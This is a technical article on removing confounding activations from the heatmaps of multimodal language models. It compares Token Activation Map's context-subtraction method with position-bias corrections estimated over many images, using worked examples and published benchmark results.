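# Removing Confounding Activations from the Heatmaps of Multimodal Models: Statistics over Many Images and Methods That Use One Input

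## How heatmaps for multimodal models are made and what contaminates them

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images and text and answers in text. A heatmap for such a model is a layer of colour over the image. Each small region gets a score, and the bright regions should mark what supported one chosen word of the answer. If a model captions a photograph "a plate with a fork", the heatmap for "fork" should be bright on the fork. Developers use these maps to trace wrong answers, compare models, and judge whether an answer is based on the right part of the image.

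Heatmaps often highlight regions that have nothing to do with the word being explained. A high score that does not come from visual evidence for that word is a confounding activation. Researchers have tried to remove these activations in two ways. One is to collect heatmaps or internal vectors from many other images (a reference set), learn which activations appear regardless of content, and discount them. The other is to use a single image and answer, and infer the confounders from the other words or from the statistics of the map itself. How well either approach works depends on how the heatmap was made.

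### From image to answer

A multimodal model typically consists of a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *See What You Are Told*). The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The projector converts each vector into a visual token, which has the same form that the language model uses for words. A heatmap has one score per visual token, so the grid sets its resolution. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 36 × 36 as an example, compared with 7 × 7 for conventional image models.

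The language model receives the patches as part of one sequence of tokens rather than as a grid. The sequence starts with the system instructions, followed by the patches row by row from top left to bottom right, and then the user's question. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, a classifier has one weight vector for each entry of the vocabulary, roughly one per word. The model scores the vector at the last position against all of these weight vectors, picks a word, appends it to the sequence and starts again. Words it has already produced, such as "plate", are therefore part of its input when it produces "fork".

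*Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion multimodal models as keeping the image and prompt fixed while filling in all answer tokens in parallel over several denoising steps. The tokens have no left-to-right order, so it is unclear which words come before a given one. A heatmap could be taken at several of the steps, but some no longer hold the full set of visual tokens.

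### Three ways of scoring a visual token

The most direct option is to draw the attention weights. In each layer the model computes a query vector q from the answer token and a key vector k from every token that it can draw on. With d as the length of these vectors, the weight that answer token i gives to token j is

α(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d )

The softmax makes the attention weights positive and makes them sum to one. Every layer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so drawing a heatmap requires selecting heads or averaging over them. A weight gives only token j's share of the mix, so a large weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is small.

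A second method skips attention and uses the classifier. Put the vectors of all visual tokens into a matrix F, one row per token, and let w be the classifier's weight vector for the word. The heatmap is

A = ReLU(F · w)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. This is the multimodal version of the Class Activation Map (CAM), a technique from image classification, and it costs one multiplication. There is an oddity in it. When the model picks its next word, it applies w at the last position in the line. The heatmap applies w at the image positions, where the model itself makes no use of the result. A bright patch therefore means that the patch's vector matches the word, which is weaker than showing that the patch produced the word.

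Grad-CAM, the usual gradient method, starts from the word's score y and asks how much y would change if each feature channel changed slightly. It averages that gradient over the grid to get one weight per channel, then adds up the channels:

weight(c) = average over the grid of ∂y / ∂F(c), and M = ReLU( Σ weight(c) · F(c) )

Li and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM and the classifier projection coincide in their setting. The score is the features times w, so the gradient for each channel is proportional to that channel's entry in w. Zuo and colleagues take gradients at an intermediate layer, where this proportionality does not hold.

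People loosely call all three kinds of map "attention heatmaps," but a bias measured in attention weights may not appear in a projection map, and a correction for one kind may not help with another.

### Where confounding activations come from

The best-known example of spill-over from other words comes from Li and colleagues, who had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, caption photographs of everyday scenes from COCO Caption. In one caption "plate" comes before "fork", and the projection map for "fork" highlights many patches that belong with "plate". They attribute this to the context tokens, meaning the prompt and the earlier answer words. Their remedy, Estimated Causal Inference, subtracts a weighted mix of the context tokens' heatmaps. The maps for words that name nothing visible are contaminated too. In one full caption, the raw maps for "with" and for the closing full stop were brighter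 than the maps for the objects.

To find out how common this is, they paired heatmaps at random and compared the distance between the two maps with the relatedness of the two words. More closely related words had more similar maps. The correlation between distance and relatedness was −0.16 over random pairs and −0.359 when they paired each word with its closest relative. The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.359 corresponds to about 13% of the variance. Some of it may not be contamination, because related words tend to name things that appear next to each other in photographs.

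A patch's position also contaminates heatmaps. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, averaged the attention from text to each visual token over many images in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model. The average rises steeply towards the end of the sequence, so the bottom of the image gets more attention whatever it shows. *ASAP* (2026) traces this to rotary position embedding, a widely used way of encoding token order under which attention tends to fade with distance. Patches from the top left of the image are farthest from the question in the sequence, so they lose the most attention.

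Researchers disagree about what causes this tilt. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) attributes it to the position code rather than to anything the model learned. Zhao and colleagues hold that it stems from training data and the next-word objective, so a new position code alone could not remove it. Early tokens can also influence everything after them, because information flows only forward, and in the experiments of *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) this effect outweighed the preference for recent tokens. It seems unsafe to assume the shape of the tilt for a model that nobody has measured. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) finds a tilt in diffusion models too, with attention concentrated on nearby answer positions and little given to distant visual tokens.

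Some visual tokens are bright in the heatmap for every word. Kang and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the same few patches draw heavy attention whether the word is "knife" or "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks, after the tokens in text models, such as the start-of-sequence marker, that draw attention without carrying much meaning. Most visual sinks lie in the background, and they have a detectable signature in their internal vectors. Blocking attention from text to these tokens barely changed benchmark performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it sharply. Zhao and colleagues observed that blank padding around an image can also act as a sink. Li and colleagues describe a different artefact in projection maps, isolated bright specks usually one to five tokens across, which they treat as salt-and-pepper noise and filter out.

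Sometimes the model really does use the wrong object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2 recognises a fire hydrant 96% of the time in a street scene, but only 83% of the time in an unusual setting such as a warehouse. When shown a street without a hydrant, the model reports one seven times as often as it does for a random hydrant-free image.

They had GPT-4 propose objects that often accompany the target, ranked real images by how clearly a detector finds each companion, and asked the model the same yes-or-no questions about images at both ends of the ranking. On COCO photographs, accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the five models they tested, fell from 96.9% with the companion object to 86.4% without it. Its rate of false reports rose from 0.3% without the companion to 6.8% with it. These figures use the most damaging companion for each target,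 so they describe bad cases more than typical ones, and the two groups of photographs may differ in other ways. A further experiment gives stronger evidence of the companion's effect. When the researchers deleted the target object's visual tokens, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the companion present, against 15.1% without it. Both percentages are probably inflated because these altered images are unlike anything in training, but the gap between them remains.

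Spill-over, position effects and sinks are errors in the map. They brighten areas where there was no evidence for the word, and a good correction should remove that brightness. But if the model itself relied on the wrong object, the brightness on that object is correct. Li and colleagues show such a case with land birds on artificial water backgrounds. The model called them waterbirds, and the map still highlighted the water after their cleaning. Removing that brightness would have hidden the reason for the error.

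Contamination is not always easy to separate from what affects the model's answer. A tilt towards the bottom of the picture misleads a reader who takes it as evidence for "fork", but it may also weaken the model's use of whatever is at the top, which is why *MCA-LLaVA* tries to correct it inside the model. Similarly, because plates make forks more likely, one cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether the bright plate is left over from an earlier word or helped the model arrive at "fork".

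### Measuring a heatmap against human outlines

To compare maps numerically, Li and colleagues score them on two kinds of word. For a word that names an object, they split the map into a bright region and a dark region with Otsu thresholding, which automatically picks the threshold that best separates high values from low ones. They then compare the bright region with a mask of the object. The score for each word is the area that the bright region and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover. If a word has several tokens, it gets the highest of their scores. Obj-IoU is the average over all object words in the dataset and ranges from 0 to 1.

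Func-IoU covers function words such as "the" and "and", for which the whole image should stay dark. The cut-off here is the average Otsu threshold of the nouns in the same image, and the score is simply the share of the map that falls below it. Prepositions and numerals do not count as function words in this metric, because they can refer to location and quantity. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

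F1-IoU = 2 · Obj-IoU · Func-IoU / (Obj-IoU + Func-IoU)

A plain average would reward a map that is dark everywhere. The harmonic mean stays low unless both parts are reasonably high, and the results for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption show why that matters:

| Heatmap | Obj-IoU (%) | Func-IoU (%) | F1-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout (combines attention across layers) | 5.74 | 96.5 | 10.83 |
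| Classifier projection, identical to Grad-CAM here | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a gradient variant) | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |

The attention maps do well on function words mostly because they highlight little of the image for any word. The projection finds objects better, though its 21% overlap is still poor, and it highlights nearly half the image for words that don't correspond to any part of it.

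### Plausible is not the same as faithful

All of these scores compare a map with what a person would mark. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful if the output depended on its bright regions. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human labels to test faithfulness, because those labels reflect what people think the model should have done. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

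Faithfulness is also harder to get at. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from different proxies can vary across tasks and models. The common proxy for heatmaps is to erase the bright parts of the input and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues state openly that their metrics measure plausibility, and they argue that erasure tests break down for multimodal models because every erasure changes the generated text, a position that others dispute. (Their supplement prints the definition of faithfulness next to the word "plausibility", which is evidently a slip.)

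A heatmap can have one of these properties without the other. A program that ignored the model and traced the outline of whatever object the word names would get a perfect Obj-IoU but explain nothing about the model. The map of the misnamed land birds loses points for highlighting the water, even though that is the most informative part of the map. Func-IoU has a less obvious form of the same weakness. Its list of function words includes pronouns and possessives, so a map scores higher if it stays dark for "her", although the model may well have used the person in the picture to choose between "his" and "her".

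## Token Activation Map: subtracting the heatmaps of earlier words

Token Activation Map cleans a heatmap in two steps. Estimated Causal Inference (ECI) first subtracts an estimate of what the map shares with the maps of the context tokens. A filter then removes isolated bright specks. Both steps reuse vectors the model computed while generating its answer, so the model doesn't need to run again.

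The name ECI comes from the potential outcome model in statistics, which defines a cause's effect as the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A word in a caption has no existing heatmap for the "without" case, so Li and colleagues estimate one from the earlier words.

### Computing the correction

Suppose a model has written "a plate with a fork" and a developer wants the map for "fork". ECI starts with a raw map for every token up to that point, including those of the prompt. Each map is a classifier projection:

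A(k) = ReLU( F · w(k) )

The visual tokens F stay the same from map to map, and only the word's weight vector w(k) changes.

Each context token then gets a weight r(k), its textual relevance to "fork". Li and colleagues compute it by applying the same projection to the text. They multiply the vector at text position k by the weight vector for "fork" and set negative results to zero. Because the model uses these text vectors to predict words, the relevance measures how readily it would have produced "fork" at that point in the text, which is related to similarity of meaning but not identical to it. A context token identical to the target gets zero relevance. Otherwise, in "a dog chasing another dog", subtracting the heatmap of the first "dog" would remove evidence for the second.

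The weighted average of the context maps is the interference map:

E = Σ r(k) · A(k) / Σ r(k)

E may be much brighter or dimmer than the map for "fork", so ECI multiplies it by a scale s before subtracting. The best s brings the two maps as close together as possible, in the sense of least squares over all patches p:

s = the value that minimises Σ ( A(p) − s · E(p) )²

Li and colleagues find s with a numerical optimiser, but a search is unnecessary. The derivative of the sum with respect to s is −2 Σ E(p) · ( A(p) − s · E(p) ), and setting it to zero gives

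s = Σ A(p) · E(p) / Σ E(p)² = ⟨A, E⟩ / ⟨E, E⟩

where the angle brackets mean "multiply patch by patch and add up". Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, use this closed form directly in a related method. In geometric terms, s · E is the projection of A onto E, and the remainder A − s · E is the part of A that no multiple of E can account for.

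Neither map has negative values, so s is zero only when the two maps have no bright patch in common. ECI therefore subtracts something whenever they overlap, whatever the reason. The dot product of the remainder and E is zero, so unless the remainder is zero wherever E is bright, it must be negative on some of those patches. ECI subtracts more than was there on these negative patches, and ReLU then sets them to zero.

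### A worked example with four patches

For example, an image might have four patches, two showing a plate, one a fork and one the background. The raw map for "fork" would be brightest on the fork but also fairly bright on the plate, and the interference map would come mostly from the heatmap of the earlier word "plate".

| | Plate, left | Plate, right | Fork | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map A for "fork" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
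| Interference map E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| s · E, with s ≈ 0.753 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| A − s · E | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The scale is s = ⟨A, E⟩ / ⟨E, E⟩ = 1.13 / 1.50 ≈ 0.753, where ⟨A, E⟩ = 0.54 + 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 1.13 and ⟨E, E⟩ = 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.50. The correction raises the fork patch's share of the map's total brightness from 43% to 97%.

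### When two words name the same thing

The arithmetic works here because "plate" and "fork" belong to different patches. But in the caption "the dog is a friendly animal", "dog" and "animal" refer to the same part of the image. If "dog" dominates the interference map for "animal", E is nearly the same as A.

Suppose an image has two dog patches and two background patches, with A = (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and E = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Then s = 1.30 / 1.47 ≈ 0.884, and the result is about (0.004, 0, 0.012, 0.012). The map for "animal" has lost almost all its brightness on the dog, and the little that remains is mostly on the background.

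The exception for identical tokens does not help, because "dog" and "animal" are different tokens, as are "dog" and "dogs". The problem can also arise within a single word, because models split rarer words into pieces, each its own token. The first piece is then part of the second piece's context, although both refer to the same object. Obj-IoU would not show this loss, because it keeps only the best-scoring piece of each word.

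An erased map can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In their examples, Li and colleagues read strong activation as a sign that a word depended on the image, and weak activation as a sign that it depended more on the text. By that rule, a developer would conclude that the model got "animal" from the text, when the correction had removed the visual evidence.

It is unclear how often subtraction removes evidence that words share. It does not always do so, since Li and colleagues show maps for colours, actions and shapes that land on the right object even though other words refer to the same region. However, these are selected examples, and Obj-IoU and Func-IoU both exclude adjectives and verbs. Li and colleagues also observe that maps for numbers are weaker than maps for objects, and suggest that the model may store some attributes within the tokens of the related object. Subtracting the map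 of an object that the text has already named could also cause this weakness. Liang and colleagues reduce the risk of removing shared evidence by reversing the weights, so that closely related context words count least.

### Can an earlier word contaminate a later map?

Li and colleagues describe the shared brightness as interference from context tokens. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) argues more specifically that if a caption mentions a horse and then its rider, the map for "rider" spreads onto the horse partly because the model's internal vector for "rider" still carries information about "horse".

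The raw map for "rider" depends only on the visual tokens F and the classifier's weights for "rider", not on that vector. When the image comes before the question and answer, as it usually does, nothing the model writes can change F. So the raw map for "fork" is the same whether the caption reads "a plate with a fork", "a fork on a plate" or just "a fork".

The plate patches must be bright for some other reason. Their vectors may have absorbed information from neighbouring patches, or the classifier's weights for "plate" and "fork" may point in similar directions. Either would also explain why related words have similar maps. (A gradient map is different, because the score it starts from does depend on the preceding text.)

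The corrected map, by contrast, depends on word order. In "a plate with a fork", ECI subtracts the plate map from the fork map. In "a fork on a plate", it subtracts the fork map from the plate map, so the fork map stays bright on the plate unless another context word removes that brightness. The same word thus gets different heatmaps in two captions with the same content and the same visual tokens. This makes it hard to accept the corrected map as the causal relation between a word and the image, as Li and colleagues present it. It is safer to read it as showing where the image matches "fork" more than it matches the earlier words, which can still help someone tell the fork from the plate.

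### Filtering out the specks

The subtraction leaves isolated bright specks behind, and Li and colleagues remove them with what they call a rank Gaussian filter. For each patch, the filter takes the nine values in a 3 × 3 window and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then replaces the patch's value with a weighted average in which the weight depends on a value's rank, with no regard to its position in the window:

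weight(n) = exp( −(n − m)² / 2c² )

Here n is the rank, m is the middle rank, and c is the standard deviation of the nine values divided by their mean. The median gets the largest weight, and the highest and lowest values get the smallest. In a nearly uniform window, c is small and the filter behaves like a plain median filter. In a more varied window, values near the median also contribute to the result.

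If a speck of 0.9 is surrounded by eight patches of 0.1, c is about 1.33 and the speck gets only 0.3% of the total weight. The filtered value is about 0.10, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary average. A plain median filter would also remove the speck, but Li and colleagues found that it removed small genuine responses too, while an ordinary Gaussian blur left clusters of noise. Their formula applies the filter to A − s · E, then applies ReLU.

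### What each step contributes

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen2-VL-2B on 5,000 COCO Caption images:

| Subtraction | Filter | Obj-IoU (%) | Func-IoU (%) | F1-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| ECI | None | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| None | Rank Gaussian | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Unweighted mean of context maps | Rank Gaussian | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 |
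| Mean weighted by attention | Rank Gaussian | 27.11 | 54.61 | 36.23 |
| ECI | Ordinary Gaussian | 26.56 | 67.78 | 38.16 |
| ECI | Rank Gaussian | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

On its own, ECI mainly darkens the maps of function words. It raises Func-IoU by 17 points but Obj-IoU by only 1.2. The filter alone raises Obj-IoU three times as much as ECI does, probably because real objects are connected shapes and smoothing makes the bright region more connected. This improves the match with a human outline but adds no information about the model. The choice of filter matters less than having one, since an ordinary Gaussian blur comes within a point of the full method's F1-IoU.

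The two steps reinforce each other. With the filter in place, adding ECI raises Obj-IoU by about 2.5 points, twice its effect without the filter. But the unweighted mean does slightly better still on objects, even though it gives "plate" and "the" the same influence on the correction for "fork". If ECI improved the object maps by finding the particular words that interfere with each object, ignoring relevance should have made those maps worse. A simpler explanation is that an average over many context maps captures whatever is bright for every word in that image, perhaps including attention sinks, and that removing this common part accounts for most of the gain.

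The relevance weights raise Func-IoU, the score for function words, by almost 19 points over the unweighted mean. This is probably due to the same effect that erased the dog. A function word has little visual evidence of its own, so a well-chosen mix of context maps can reproduce nearly all of its raw map, and subtracting that mix leaves almost nothing. A nearly empty map scores well for "the" but would be a mistake for "animal", and the formula has no term that separates the two cases.

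ECI dims the maps overall, so it could also distort Func-IoU, whose cut-off comes from the nouns in the same image. As a safeguard, Li and colleagues score the first word of the answer with the map of the first prompt token, which keeps its original brightness because no text precedes it. If the noun maps have become far too dim, the cut-off drops, this unprocessed map exceeds it, and the score falls.

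Their other evidence for ECI is a placebo test. They replaced the target word's map with that of a random earlier token and scored it against the target's outline. Obj-IoU fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of the score for the target's own map, and they conclude that the causal effect is significant. The test shows that maps differ from word to word, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because raw maps would probably also score poorly after the same swap. A random earlier token is also often a function word or part of the prompt, with no object to find. A better placebo would keep the target's map and subtract the maps of unrelated words. Subtracting the unweighted mean comes close to that test, and it didn't lower the object scores.

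### Results on other models and datasets

The improvement is not peculiar to one model. Li and colleagues ran the full method on seven open models from the LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and on two further datasets with longer descriptions. All three scores improved in every combination of model and dataset. The average gains over the raw projection, in percentage points, were:

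| Dataset | Requested length | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Caption | One sentence | +4.98 | +16.47 | +8.01 |
| GranDf | About two sentences | +1.55 | +27.15 | +4.88 |
| OpenPSG | About three sentences | +3.32 | +33.50 | +8.35 |

Function words account for most of the gain everywhere. Object scores improve less on the longer descriptions, as expected if more text means more earlier words for the same object. But length can't be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in their images and outlines, and OpenPSG shows a larger object gain than GranDf despite its longer descriptions. Absolute scores remain low, with the best Obj-IoU in any combination at 30.88%, for LLaVA-1.5-13B on OpenPSG. The seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and Li and colleagues left out very large models because of hardware limits.

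The benefit also depends on the kind of map. Li and colleagues applied the two steps to Layer-CAM, a gradient method that weights each location separately and already produces dark maps for most function words. On COCO Caption, the steps raised Obj-IoU by 5 points but lowered Func-IoU by 8.

### Does ECI need other images?

In *Diffusion-CAM*, Zuo and colleagues describe the method differently. They write that ECI "relies on cross-image frequency analysis to identify confounders", and that this makes it unusable when a diffusion multimodal model processes a single input. If they were right, ECI would belong with the methods that use a reference set.

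This is inconsistent with the equations. The interference map is a sum over the prompt tokens and earlier answer tokens of one input, and the scale s comes from a sum over the patches of one image. The calculation uses no reference set and does not count how often a patch lights up across images. The abstract in the ICCV 2025 proceedings also attributes the problem to "earlier context tokens" and mentions no other images. Fanelli and colleagues, who applied the method to paintings, and Liang and colleagues, who built on it, both describe it as working on the preceding text. Li and colleagues used many images to show that related words have similar maps, but this analysis motivated the method and is not part of the correction.

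ECI depends on which answer words came before the target, and parallel decoding leaves no such order, as Zuo and colleagues stress elsewhere in their paper. That is a reason to look for an alternative, though they give a different one. One could subtract only the maps of the prompt, those of all the other answer words, or those of words that the model settled on at an earlier denoising step. Each choice produces a different interference map. The second would subtract the map of "plate" from that of "fork" and vice versa. The replacement that Zuo and colleagues propose, Single-Instance Causal Debiasing, looks for confounders in repeated words and statistical outliers.

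They nevertheless report scores for Token Activation Map as a baseline on a diffusion model. Its Obj-IoU is 15.21% on COCO Caption, compared with 19.93% for plain Grad-CAM, and 20.39% on GranDf, compared with 17.82% for Grad-CAM. They do not explain how they adapted the method or which words they counted as context, so the figures are weak evidence about ECI as published. The figures also cannot be compared with the 27.37% that Li and colleagues obtained, because the model and images were different.

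### What the method shows on paintings

Fanelli and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of paintings, where the link between words and regions is less clear. They asked Qwen2-VL-2B to describe the content and style of each of the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt, an online art collection. A second language model picked out 12,878 phrases and sorted them into five kinds. For each phrase, the researchers averaged the corrected maps of its tokens and measured how widely the brightness spread. Their main measure, normalised entropy, is 0 when a single patch holds all the brightness and 1 when every patch has an equal share.

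| Kind of phrase | Phrases | Entropy | Brightness in the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named figures, such as "Madonna" | 197 | 0.949 | 31.2% |
| Concrete objects, such as "woman" | 6,241 | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| Artist, title, date or origin | 726 | 0.960 | 28.2% |
| Style, such as "loose brushwork" | 3,542 | 0.965 | 26.4% |
| Mood, such as "serene" | 2,172 | 0.968 | 25.9% |

The order is intuitive, with objects more localised than moods. It also held among phrases of equal length, so it can't be explained by longer phrases looking more diffuse because they average more maps. But the differences are small, and all five kinds are near the diffuse end of the scale.

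The correction itself may have contributed to the pattern. A prompt that asks for content and style encourages the model to name objects first and discuss style afterwards. ECI would then subtract the object maps from the style maps, making the style maps more diffuse. Repeating the measurement on raw maps would show how much of the difference comes from the model, but Fanelli and colleagues report results only for corrected maps.

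They also compared the maps with outlines drawn by SAM 3, a model that segments whatever a text phrase names. The average overlap was 0.233 for concrete objects and 0.194 for named figures, with the heatmaps forming loose blobs around much tighter outlines. They excluded the 35% of object phrases and 46% of named figures for which SAM 3 found nothing. SAM 3 also made mistakes, such as marking the two cherubs along with the Christ Child in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, where the heatmap concentrated on the child.

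The multimodal model named the right artist in about 82% of the cases where it named one, but only about 28% of the titles it gave were right, according to a language model that checked the answers against the records. The shape and strength of the heatmaps did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The only useful signal was the share of a phrase's total score that came from the image rather than from the preceding text. This share averaged 0.93 for correct artists and 0.85 for wrong ones, but did not differ significantly between correct and wrong titles.

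The signal is a weak test for incorrect artist attributions. Given one correct and one incorrect attribution, it would rank them in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The association disappeared when the researchers compared each phrase with the rest of the description of the same painting. The signal therefore seems to reflect how much the whole description drew on the image, rather than whether the artist's name in particular is correct.

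## Averaging heatmaps over many images, and why one image is not enough

"Cross-image frequency analysis" is a sensible idea, although Zuo and colleagues are wrong to attribute it to Estimated Causal Inference (ECI). If a patch is bright in the heatmaps of a thousand unrelated photographs, its brightness probably has little to do with what any one photograph shows.

A simple model shows what such a comparison can recover. Suppose the heatmap value of image i at patch p is the sum of three parts:

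H(i, p) = E(i, p) + B(p) + N(i, p)

E is the visual evidence, which changes from image to image. B is a bias that is the same in every image, such as higher values towards the bottom. N is random noise that averages to zero.

One image's heatmap does not contain enough information to separate E from B. A score of 0.8 for a patch near the bottom could be 0.8 evidence and no bias, 0.3 evidence and 0.5 bias, or all bias, and each split fits the map exactly. Smoothing can reduce the noise, but it does not remove a gradual tilt. Separating evidence from bias therefore requires an assumption from outside the map. ECI, for example, assumes that the context tokens' maps indicate what to remove.

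Averaging over n images gives

average(p) = B(p) + Ē(p) + error

where Ē(p) is the typical amount of evidence at that patch. The error is about σ/√n, with σ standing for how much the patch's value varies between images. If σ is 0.3, the error is 0.06 with 25 images and about 0.0095 with 1,000.

Ē(p) does not shrink as n grows. If evidence falls equally often on every patch, Ē is the same everywhere, and the average heatmap is the bias plus a constant. If evidence falls more often on some patches, the average mixes the bias with Ē, and adding images only makes the estimate of that mixture more precise. Averaging therefore also relies on an assumption, that evidence is spread evenly across patches, but people can check it by looking at where objects appear in the reference set.

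### Counting how often a patch lights up

Instead of averaging brightness, one can count. Choose a threshold t and compute

f(p) = (number of images with H(i, p) > t) / n

This is the cross-image frequency of patch p. If the images are independent, its standard error is √( f(1 − f) / n ). For a patch with f = 0.9, that is 0.06 at n = 25 and 0.0095 at n = 1,000. At n = 1, f can only be 0 or 1, so the frequency map is the heatmap with its values rounded to bright or dark. The formula then gives a standard error of zero because there is only one image, not because the estimate is certain.

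Small reference sets also produce false alarms, because a heatmap has many patches. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, uses 576 visual tokens per image. If each patch lit up in half of all images by chance, about one patch would light up in at least 20 of 25 images.

Counting how often a patch exceeds a threshold can give a different ranking from averaging its scores. A patch that scores 0.3 in every image has the same average as one that scores 3.0 in a tenth of the images and zero in the rest, but with a threshold of 0.2, their frequencies are 1 and 0.1. Counting therefore ranks the constant patch higher, and that patch is the better candidate for a shared bias. Counting also prevents one extreme image from dominating the result, but it ignores how bright the patch was.

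The count also depends on the threshold. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, a 2026 reassessment of unusual tokens in image encoders, sets its threshold at the 98th percentile of the length of the tokens' internal vectors, so 2% of tokens always count as outliers, even in a model where none stand out. A fixed threshold works better when the data have a natural gap, which heatmap scores rarely do. *Mind the Spike* (2026) measured extreme internal activations in 25 multimodal models, using 300 images for each and a threshold of 1,000. None of the 7,500 peak values fell between 970 and 1,186, so any threshold in that range would have given the same count.

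No published method appears to clean heatmaps by counting how often each visual token is active across images. Researchers have instead used such counts to diagnose models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) plots how often each position in DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, holds a token with an unusually long vector. The researchers traced vertical stripes in the plot to a training step that shrank a 16 × 16 grid of position codes to 7 × 7 without smoothing, and the stripes disappeared once they added smoothing. A single image has too few of these tokens to reveal such a pattern.

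### Dividing out position bias

The most developed corrections based on reference sets come from token pruning, which discards visual tokens partway through the model to save computation. FastV, a common baseline, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention at an early layer. If attention is biased towards the bottom of the image, FastV may keep tokens for empty pavement and discard those for the relevant object.

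Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Pruner*, measured the tilt by showing each model 1,000 random COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe the provided image." They recorded the attention from the last text token to each visual token and averaged it over the photographs. For a new image, they divide by this average:

A_rel(p) = A(p) / ( A_bias(p) + ε )

The constant ε, about 10⁻⁷, prevents division by zero. A result of 2 means the patch gets twice its usual attention. This step is described as a subtraction in one of the paper's captions, but the equation uses division. The shape of the average differed from model to model.

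They describe the average as the model's default attention when there is no meaningful visual information. But the photographs are full of objects, so the average also contains the typical evidence Ē.

The gains are largest on tasks that ask a model to locate an object from a description. With 40% of the visual tokens left, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 85.9% of its original performance, compared with 70.8% under FastV. With a tenth of the visual tokens left, InternVL-2.5-8B kept 85.7%, compared with 34.5% under FastV. These figures are for the complete pruner, which also selects tokens for variety. Zhang and colleagues tested the correction alone on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and in their chart it scored above FastV but below the complete method.

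Zhao and colleagues also divide, but they compare two ways of estimating the bias. One is the plain average at each position. The other is a smooth curve fitted to the attention values by least squares:

trend(x) = c · e^(k·x)

Here x runs from 0 at the first visual token to 1 at the last, and k measures the strength of the tilt. For FastV on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, k was 0.91, so the last token gets about 2.5 times as much attention as the first.

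They also counted how often FastV keeps each position across images. The same kind of curve fitted to those counts had k = 2.56, a thirteenfold difference between its two ends. Thresholding can thus turn a moderate difference in brightness between positions into an extreme difference in how often they are kept, because a small advantage is often enough to put a token above the cut-off.

Their other correction deals with padding, the blank area that LLaVA-1.5 adds to make an image square. They set its attention to zero. This needs no reference set, since the software knows where it put the padding. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 visual tokens left after pruning:

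| Score used for pruning | Average over ten benchmarks | POPE (tests for reports of absent objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention (FastV) | 59.6 | 72.0 |
| Divided by the plain average | 59.8 | 76.7 |
| Divided by the fitted curve | 61.7 | 77.6 |
| Fitted curve, padding set to zero | 62.5 | 83.1 |
| No pruning | 63.1 | 85.9 |

The plain average barely helped overall. It lowered the score on eight of the ten benchmarks, but large gains on the other two made up for the losses. Zhao and colleagues blame noise in the average, but random error should be small when the reference set is large. With 1,000 images, it is only about 3% of the standard deviation between images.

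Some of the apparent noise may be real structure. LLaVA-1.5 reads its 24 × 24 grid row by row, so a bright strip down the middle of the average heatmap would appear as a bump every 24 tokens on a plot along the sequence. If the bumps come from objects in the middle of the photographs, dividing by the average weakens the evidence for those objects, whereas dividing by the smooth curve preserves it because the curve can't follow the bumps.

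Zhao and colleagues also found that a clear tilt remained after they divided by the plain average. This can't happen on the images that went into the average, because dividing each of those maps by their average and then averaging the results gives exactly 1 at every patch. The remaining tilt suggests that the images they plotted differed from the reference images.

The gains from the two corrections in their full method overlap. On three benchmarks, the fitted curve alone improved FastV by 2.0 points and removing the padding alone improved it by 2.2, but together they added only 2.6. The full correction's benefit also depends on the pruner, ranging from 0.4 to 2.9 points across the six pruning methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

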